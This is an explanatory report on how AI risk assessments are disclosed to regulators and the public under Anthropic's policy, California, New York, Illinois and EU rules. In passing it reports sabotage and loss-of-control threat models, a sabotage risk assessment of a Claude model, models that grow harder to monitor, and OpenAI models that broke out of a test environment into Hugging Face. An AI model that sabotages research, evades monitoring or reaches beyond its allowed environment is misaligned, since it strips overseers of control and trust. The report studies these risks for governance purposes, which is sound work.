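# Disclosure of AI Risk Assessments to Regulators and the Public

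## What does an AI risk assessment contain, and which parts can be disclosed?

An AI risk assessment documents what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards against it are sufficient. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models write these assessments, as do employers, lenders and public agencies that use software to make or help make decisions such as whom to hire or who receives a benefit. Laws in the United States and the European Union increasingly require these organisations to disclose their findings to a government body or the public, though mostly in summary form.

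*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them publicly acknowledge none. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it manages its risks well or does not manage them. A published document solves this problem only to the extent that readers can check what it contains, and organisations have much freedom in deciding how much checkable information to disclose.

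### Who writes an assessment, and when

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, writes the risk assessment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework. In-house specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company offers to the public. It also covers models used inside the company, often before or without a release, if they pose certain risks well beyond those in earlier reports. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on the period before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's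 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories first set up a safety framework, then identify risks through inventories, scenario analysis and consultation with experts, and then analyse those risks.

A Risk Report begins with threat models, which are specific accounts of how a model might lead to catastrophe. In one, the model helps people with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. In another, a model sabotages research at a company that relies heavily on it. For each threat, the report gives test results and other evidence about what the model can do and tends to do, describes the safeguards and how well they work, and gives a reasoned conclusion about the remaining risk. It ends with an overall rating and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risk. The first Risk Report, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is over a hundred pages long.

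An assessment of a hiring tool deals with more ordinary harms, and the organisation that uses the tool writes it. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) finalised rules on this in September 2025. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) ranks them among the most significant regulations yet under the state's consumer privacy law. CPPA (2026) gives the example of an employer that plans to videotape job interviews and let emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire, with no human involved. The employer must complete an assessment before it starts doing this. Employees who handle the data must take part, and the employer may bring in experts on bias or consumer groups. If the vendor trained the tool on personal information, the vendor must give the employer the facts needed for the assessment.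 The report states the specific purpose, the personal information involved, the logic of the tool with its assumptions and limitations, how the employer will use the output, and the planned safeguards. The employer must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a safeguard becoming less effective.

The California wording requires a business to "identify and document in a risk assessment report" its purpose and its safeguards, but only to "identify" the benefits and the negative impacts, which may include discrimination and lost economic opportunities. Read literally, the business has to weigh the harms but need not write them into the report that the agency could later demand.

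Both procedures leave the assessment with a party that has a stake in the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what happens to the model. In California, someone with a say in whether to launch the tool must approve the assessment. Involving decision-makers is sound because the assessment can't affect their decision if it never reaches them. But their involvement also means that outsiders who want to rely on the conclusion need some way to test it.

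### From the final finding to the raw records

An AI risk assessment has a stated conclusion, which is its final finding, and an underlying analysis, which covers the threat scenarios, test methods, results, assumptions, uncertainties and reasoning behind that finding. An organisation can disclose these in layers, and readers can check different things at each layer.

The least a company can disclose about a risk assessment is that it did one. California's routine filing comes close to this. A business tells the agency how many assessments it carried out and which categories of personal information they involved, and an executive attests to the filing under penalty of perjury. The business must send the full report only if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it, and then within 30 days. From the filing alone, the agency learns that a named person has taken responsibility,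 but not what the assessment concluded. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that the equivalent statement about a review by outside evaluators working inside an AI company could create a false sense of security, if people take the fact of a review as evidence that the company's practices were adequate.

The final finding gives outsiders a position they can hold the organisation to and compare over time. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Readers could see that the estimate had risen, but not how probable a disaster would have to be before the rating changed again. Nor could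 they use a rating for one kind of risk to judge the others. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, judged another passage in Anthropic's report more serious than the rating: for eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed this in the body of the report, so people who read only the headline rating would have missed it.

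Test results include numbers, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or the share of attacks a filter stopped. Readers can use these to compare models and check whether a score crossed a threshold the company had set. It is harder to tell what a score means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in the real world. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out, or that a safeguard was switched on during the test. A claim that a model performs "above human average" depends on which humans the testers chose. Both examples come from the literature surveyed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical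 and biological capabilities.

The standard from McCaslin and colleagues in effect lists what belongs in the next layer, the methods and threat scenarios. A report should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. It should also give the number of test items and runs, the exact model version, the safeguards active at the time, the techniques used to get the model's best performance, the statistical uncertainty, and a human or other baseline. This information lets a specialist judge whether the test could have detected the danger if it were there. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports frequently omit such basics, and that developers sometimes alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the change. They recommend that developers give any details that could help a malicious reader to an independent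 third party instead, and print that party's statement in the report.

Even with good methods and accurate results, an assessment needs to include the full reasoning from evidence to conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would, through misaligned actions of its own, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The finding rests on several claims. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. They did not think these two claims sufficient, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. A reader who has all this can see which claim would fail first. The claim about skill, for instance, weakens with every more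 capable model, whatever happens to the claim about goals. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers related material: decision criteria fixed in advance, analyses of how far the results depend on particular choices, and a record of unresolved disputes over interpretation. The reasoning matters because a finding can be right even if the evidence presented for it is inadequate. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), for example, agreed with one of Anthropic's published findings but judged that the evidence in the report did not establish it.

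The raw records behind a written assessment include transcripts of tests, logs of what AI agents did inside the company, and incident reports. A reader can use them to check the assessment against what happened. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that such records may show that tests relied on weak attacks, missed parts of the system, or otherwise overstated how robust a safeguard was. Even a long and careful report may not reveal these problems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that their own proposals have the same limit, since a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside has the access to check. Raw records are also limited, because they are bulky, take expertise to read, and contain nothing from tests that nobody ran.

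Two common forms of disclosure, summary and redaction, can apply to any of these layers. A summary's author chooses which parts of the analysis to include, so it may contain a little of everything or only the favourable parts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which there may be pressure to leave out because it caused no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing the scope of testing, the capability evaluations and the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, but allows it to redact or summarise where necessary. Redaction removes passages before a document is released, but readers can at least see the gaps if the author marks them. Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the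 public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. This is a useful test of whether redaction has gone too far, and it works for any of the layers above. A bare finding does not give readers enough information to make that assessment, and in most cases neither does a table of scores.

### A hypothetical example: 20 attempts and 300

Suppose two companies each build a filter to stop a model from helping with weapons. Both publish the same statement, that no attempt to defeat the filter succeeded, but Company A made 20 attempts and Company B made 300.

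A record of zero successes does not establish a success rate of zero. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. A common convention is to take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

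p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This 95% upper bound is about 14% for Company A (n = 20) and about 1% for Company B (n = 300). Company A's test results are therefore consistent with a filter that lets through one attack in seven, while Company B's are hard to reconcile with a rate much above one in a hundred. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is about 78% at Company A's bound and just under 10% at Company B's.

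These are bounds, not estimates, so Company A's filter may be as good as its rival's. But Company A has much weaker grounds for thinking so, and readers can see this only from the underlying analysis, not from the sentence it published.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they represent the attacks the filter will face. If Company B's 300 attempts were 15 ideas, each reworded 20 times, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, then n is effectively 15, the bound rises to about 18%, and Company B has weaker evidence than Company A. If the testers were employees who had only an afternoon, the bound holds for similar attackers but has little bearing on a determined expert. A reader would find the number of attempts in the test results and their variety in the description of methods, but would need the transcripts to confirm that the description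 is accurate. The same arithmetic applies to a hiring tool. An employer that rechecks 20 randomly chosen rejections and finds no mistakes has not ruled out an error rate of 14%.

### How much, to which body, and whether in public

Anyone who drafts a disclosure rule must decide how much of the assessment the organisation has to disclose, which government body should receive it, and whether the public may read it. These decisions are separate, so a rule can fall between full publication and full secrecy. For example, it can let a regulator receive the full analysis in confidence while the public gets a summary.

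Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that companies tell the public in general terms what they use internal models for, such as coding help or producing training data. Regulators and trusted third parties would learn which parts of the development process the models are used in and how much they do without supervision. Anthropic (2025) did something similar with its pilot report, though without a government body. It redacted the public version but let METR, an internal review team and technical staff more broadly read the removed passages. It also asked METR and the internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

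A company that publishes its full analysis has also settled the other two choices, because any agency can read what the public can read. Otherwise, an argument about one choice often doesn't apply to another. The fear that a detailed threat scenario might instruct an attacker is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it secure. Likewise, if an agency has no staff able to interpret test transcripts, that is a reason to send them to a different recipient or hire more staff, and does not show that the company should keep them to itself.

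## What must developers of frontier models disclose today?

California's disclosure law for frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. All four laws entitle the public to at most a summary of the risk assessment. The three state governments also receive summaries, while the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises companies that offer these models in Europe, receives most of the underlying analysis.

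### What California requires developers to publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, requires two public documents. The legislature's reasons appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

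The frontier AI framework describes how a large frontier developer generally intends to assess its models and manage their risks, but not what it found about any particular model. It covers how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

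The findings belong in the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For developers with revenue of $500 million or less, the report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, a longer technical document about the model.

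SB 53 sets no minimum content for these summaries. A developer does not have to say how many times it ran a test, which version of the model it tested, which threat scenarios it considered, or how it got from the results to its conclusion. Either company in the earlier example of the two weapons filters could report that no attempt to defeat its filter succeeded, without saying whether it made 20 attempts or 300, and that would still seem to count as a summary of a result. The act encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

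The subject matter is narrow as well. A catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The deaths or damage must also come from a single incident, so the definition excludes harms that build up over many small ones. The summaries cover only assessments a company conducts under its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework has less to summarise.

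The main protection against a misleading summary is a ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban would also cover statements outside the required documents, such as in a blog post or an interview, but it does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reported nine reassuring tests and left out a tenth, alarming one might well break this rule. Because a brief but honest summary would comply, the ban affects how accurate a summary is much more than how long it is. Proving a breach would usually require the analysis that the summary leaves out.

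### What the state learns about internal use

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to third parties for use. Giving an outside evaluator access does not count as deployment, and neither does internal use. A company could therefore use its most capable model for its own research for months without publishing anything specific about it.

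California requires separate, confidential reports for this period. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule without the office's approval, as long as it communicates that schedule in writing.

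The clause that creates the duty requires developers to send only a summary of their assessments, though some law-firm notes state that they send the assessments themselves. The confusion may come from the clause that keeps these documents from the public, which refers to "a report of assessments". The clause that creates the duty also does not require the company to carry out an assessment in any given quarter. The obligation to assess comes indirectly from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses the risks of internal use and which the company must follow.

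The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act, as are reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, which developers must normally submit within 15 days. From January 2027 the office will report on these incidents each year to the legislature and the governor, but only in anonymised, aggregated form. The act requires no equivalent report on the internal-use summaries, so the state need not disclose even how many it has received.

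The exemption limits only what the public can demand from the agency, so a developer may still publish what it sends. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for instance, already cover some models that the company uses only internally.

### Redactions, and who may read what lies beneath them

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, but only where publishing the information would expose its trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity, endanger the public or US national security, or break a state or federal law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

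A developer's explanation of its redactions can be useful. If it says that it cut two paragraphs about a way around its biological-weapons filter because publishing them would endanger the public, readers learn that a weakness existed, roughly where it lay, and why they can't see the details. A note that cites only trade secrets would help them much less. In both cases the developer makes the initial judgement about what to redact, and the act gives readers no procedure for contesting it.

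The clause also has less effect than it appears to, because developers only have to publish summaries. Read literally, it covers passages redacted from a summary but not material that was never included, so it does not require a developer to describe, justify or retain what it leaves out. This gives companies an odd incentive to disclose less. A company that publishes its full assessment with three passages blacked out must explain all three and store the originals, but it could avoid both duties by publishing a two-page summary that omits the other hundred pages.

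The act's provisions on publication, internal-use summaries, redaction and incident reporting do not entitle the state to read the unredacted text or the full assessment behind a summary. The five-year retention rule would make most sense if some official could later demand the text, but it names no one who can. If the attorney general sued a developer over a false statement, he or she could presumably obtain the retained material through the ordinary rules of evidence-gathering. But the state would first need grounds for a lawsuit, and those grounds might be in the redacted passages.

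California officials can demand an employer's full risk assessment for automated decisions, but SB 53 gives no official a comparable right to the assessment of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the final form set by a March 2026 amendment. The Assembly's print of that amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), repeats California's provisions on summaries, false statements, redaction and five-year retention almost word for word. Like California's act, it does not give the state a right to read unredacted text.

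The differences mostly strengthen the agency that receives the documents, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Developers need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas the Californian version requires them only to describe their approach. The office's annual report, due from January 2028, may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore in principle publish information about internal use, provided this did not compromise trade secrets or security.

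The most important difference is that the office can write rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, so New York could ask for more than summaries without passing another law. The examples in the text are modest: information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and delivery of the frameworks to the office. It is uncertain whether a rule could require full assessments, since a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately chose summaries.

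New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from public requests, but the Assembly's print contains a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the error, because section 1422 provides for confidential submission. The error shows how closely the drafters followed California's model, in which the equivalent reference is correct.

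Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, Public Act 104-0538) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need not have a framework until 1 January 2028. During 2027 they must therefore summarise assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, because any large frontier developer subject to California's law already has a framework. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives the internal-use summaries and, as in New York, must agree to any alternative schedule.

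Only Illinois requires the public summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not prescribe common fields, which would let a researcher collect every developer's stated results automatically and notice when one changed a claim or dropped a test. The format also adds no information to a summary. If a developer reports only that "no attempt succeeded", readers still won't know how many attempts there were.

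From 2028, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of published documents, but both the state and the public receive the auditor's report with redactions. The state's freedom-of-information exemption covers any unredacted audit report held by the agency or the attorney general. The legislature evidently expected that officials might obtain one, but gave them no right to demand it.

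### What New York's 2025 bill would have required

New York came closer than the other two states to giving officials the fuller text. The bill as introduced in March 2025, published by the New York State Senate, would have entitled the attorney general to read a developer's unredacted safety and security protocol on request. The protocol was similar to what is now the framework, but had to describe the testing procedure in detail. The bill would also have required developers to commission a yearly audit and allowed the attorney general to read the auditor's full report.

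The legislature dropped the audit and slightly narrowed the right of access before it passed the bill in June 2025. In the version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could obtain the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law-firm summary, slightly overstates this as access to the unredacted protocol. Still, a developer could have cited trade secrets to withhold a passage only from the public, not from the state.

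Under the 2025 bill, developers also had to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment that the law or their own protocol required, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. Had this rule survived, a specialist with the records could have rerun a test and checked the score, which is not possible from a summary. The bill gave the attorney general a right to see the protocol on request, but not the test records. It also did not require companies to publish the results of their assessments, even in summary.

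Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments would remove or replace most of the bill. Hochul objected in an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, celebrated the signing as a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies in the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

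Lawmakers introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and the governor signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole 2025 article with a new one modelled on California's act. It removed the right to the protocol, the duty to keep replicable test records, and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

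The governor's objection explains some of these deletions better than others. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for deciding whether a company may release a product, but the rule on test records and the right to the protocol were both fairly specific. A more plausible reason for removing those two is to align the two states' laws, since California's act contained neither and companies benefit from having one set of rules.

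The public and the state gained something from the exchange. The 2025 bill would have let New Yorkers read how a company tested its models but not what it found. The amended act requires summaries of the findings, covers internal use and provides for an office funded by developers. The 2025 bill prohibited knowingly misleading "omissions" from the required documents, a word the amendment does not use. The amendment instead bans misleading statements even if the developer did not know they were misleading, which is stricter in one respect, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Overall, New York now requires companies to disclose more of their conclusions but gives officials fewer ways to check them.

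### What the EU's Model Report must contain and justify

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term covers large-scale harm from the most advanced models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

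The Code of Practice translates these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter on safety and security concerns only what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". According to CSET, signatories gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker, expressly stating that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55, but does not have to provide the particular report required of signatories.

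The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls this document the Safety and Security Model Report. In its central part, the company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed for. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

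Under the clause on conditions, a company whose finding rested partly on its model's lack of skill at sabotage, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4, would have to state in advance that greater skill would undermine the finding. If the model gained that skill, the company would have to update its report. The AI Office would therefore know which events should make it doubt the finding.

The Model Report must also contain the supporting evidence. Signatories describe how they identified and modelled each risk, their assumptions about how people would use the model, and where they were uncertain. They compare the estimated risk with and without safeguards. They also provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, the techniques for bringing out the model's full abilities, and comparisons with human performance where applicable. The AI Office,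 unlike a reader of a California disclosure, should therefore learn whether a filter withstood 20 or 300 attempts to bypass it.

The company also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can therefore read some of the raw records, but a problem may not appear in so few. If one in ten transcripts from a test would show, for instance, that the model had misunderstood the task, the chance that none of five random transcripts would show it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 transcripts. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the company to supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, but only if the AI Office asks for them.

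Signatories also report several things that the American summaries need not mention. They describe the limitations of their safeguards, the access and resources they gave internal and external testers, and how they expect to develop the model over the next six months. They attach available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, or justify having used none. They also report developments that could change the risks more generally. One example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to read, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on monitoring that reasoning. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

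### When the AI Office receives it

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact passages only if national security laws that apply to it require this. These laws need not be European, so an American company could presumably rely on American ones. A signatory may not withhold anything from the AI Office to protect trade secrets, although California lets companies redact trade secrets from the only version that anyone outside the company is entitled to read.

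The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. But it must provide an interim report without delay, containing the justification, the account of how it decided to proceed, and the wider changes in risk, though not necessarily the test results. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence that it is acceptably safe. Even a company that reports on time is informing the regulator of a decision it has already made, since the Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

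Signatories must update the report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as a serious incident or a significant gain in the model's abilities. For their most capable models on the market, they must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, for example if they will release a more capable model within a month. They must also send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model, and give them to the AI Office on request.

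The Code is weaker than the American laws in its coverage of models that a company only ever uses internally. Releasing a model on the European market triggers the first Model Report, so these internal models do not get reports of their own. A report on a released model must describe any use of that model to develop or oversee other models, and outline how the company expects its next, more advanced models to differ. California's quarterly summary covers internal models, but it is much less detailed than a Model Report.

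### What the European public may read

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine those safeguards. It need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through a full assessment.

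The duty therefore applies only if publication is necessary, and Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides that, so at first the company will. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, since outside researchers find flaws that a regulator misses. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk without the public's help. The measure does not settle this dispute. Unlike California's law, it also sets no fixed time for publication and does not require the company to explain what it has removed.

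Californians have a firmer legal right to a summary than Europeans do. The difference is smaller in practice, because Europeans can also read a transparency report on a company's website, and a company that releases the same model in both places has to satisfy the stricter publication rule anyway. The full Model Report stays with the AI Office, and none of the three state laws entitles an American agency to a copy.

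The Code relies on Article 78 of the AI Act to protect confidentiality. That article requires authorities applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. The Code also preserves existing confidentiality duties, including commercial ones, to the extent that EU law requires them. Its safety chapter has no separate public-records exemption like those in the American statutes, so a European who wanted to read a Model Report would have to overcome the general confidentiality rules, and the Code gives the public no right to the full text.

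### Enforcement since August 2026 and the evidence on compliance

The EU's duties for these providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a company that signed the Code sends a Model Report with too little detail, the Commission can therefore demand more information and test the model itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, which may limit how much of this work the Commission can do.

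The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He had found supervision very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way. He does not reveal any company's answers, so the requests show that the AI Office is supervising providers but not whether those providers comply.

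Incidents have prompted sharper statements. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Benifei was complaining about incident notification, which the Code covers separately from the Model Report, but even a complete risk assessment can be out of date a week later if the regulator isn't told what has happened since.

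By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests and an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding obligations rest on the providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking evaluation results. The Commission's questions lend their argument some support, because a regulator with complete and current Model Reports should already know many of the answers, although some of the incidents may have been too recent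 to appear in them. The steps reported so far are requests and warnings, not fines or recalls.

In the United States, New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so nobody can yet observe compliance with them. In California, anyone can check whether a large frontier developer has published a framework and whether its transparency reports contain the required summaries. Checking whether a summary fairly represents the assessment is harder, since it requires access to the assessment. Outsiders have almost no way to check compliance with the duty to report on internal use, because the summaries submitted under that duty are exempt from public records requests and the state's annual report will cover only incidents. Evidence of compliance would have to come from the state, the companies or a whistleblower.

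The table below compares what each regime guarantees. Companies may publish more than it requires, and some do.

| Regime | What the public gets | What the government gets | What neither is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The framework; a transparency report with summaries of assessments and results, in which the developer must explain any redactions | The public documents; a confidential summary of internal-use assessments, normally every three months; incident reports, normally within 15 days | The full assessments, the unredacted text and the test records |
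| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same documents as in California | The same kinds of document as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; the office must agree to any other schedule for summaries and may add requirements by rule | The full assessments, the unredacted text and the test records, unless future rules require them |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | The same documents, with machine-readable summaries; a redacted audit report | The public documents; a confidential summary of internal-use assessments, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours | The full assessments and the unredacted text, although the auditor may read the latter |
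| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026; terms shown are for signatories) | A summarised framework and Model Report, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them; further samples and documents on request | A Model Report on a model that the company uses only internally |

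## What is disclosed about AI used in hiring, credit and public services?

The frontier-model laws apply to a few companies, but far more organisations use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a visa. The rules on disclosing their assessments differ widely. California businesses will file a count of their assessments and hand over the reports if an official asks. European organisations mostly keep theirs internal. Canadian federal departments publish their answers to a scored questionnaire, and employers in New York City publish a few ratios.

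### What California businesses file

No business has yet had to file anything under California's risk assessment rules. According to a table of deadlines from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a business must assess a new high-risk activity before starting it, but has until 31 December 2027 to assess one already running before 2026. The first filing, due on 1 April 2028, covers 2026 and 2027, and later ones are annual. The agency might therefore not learn of an assessment finished in January 2026 until about 27 months later.

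The agency's announcement, CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), describes the filing as an attestation plus "a summary of their risk assessment information". This summary is only the tally of assessments and data categories described earlier, not a summary of each assessment. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, which explains each change to the rules, businesses must break the count down by type of activity.

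In the agency's own example, an employer lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. The employer's filing would show one assessment of a system that makes significant decisions and the categories of information involved, but not that the system reads emotions or even that the decisions are about jobs.

Officials can use such a filing to notice a large lender that reports no assessments, but they need to request the full report to judge whether an assessment was done carefully. The agency's account of the rule does not say that officials must suspect wrongdoing before requesting a report, so they could presumably request reports at random. Businesses must keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the activity continues, whichever is longer, so older reports should still be available.

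The public gets less information than the agency does. State law requires the agency to publish a summary of the assessments that businesses file, but the filings are tallies, so the summary can contain little more than totals.

### How the "abridged" assessment disappeared

The agency originally planned to collect more. CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations*, a fact sheet on the 2024 draft, describes an "abridged risk assessment" that every business would have submitted with its certification. The business would have identified the activity that triggered the assessment, its reasons for that activity, the types of personal information needed and the protections in place. The agency would have learned why the employer wanted the emotion-recognition software and how it planned to protect applicants.

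Even this version left out the central part of the analysis. Officials would have read about the safeguards, but the fact sheet's listed contents include neither the harms to consumers that the safeguards were meant to address nor the weighing of those harms against the benefits.

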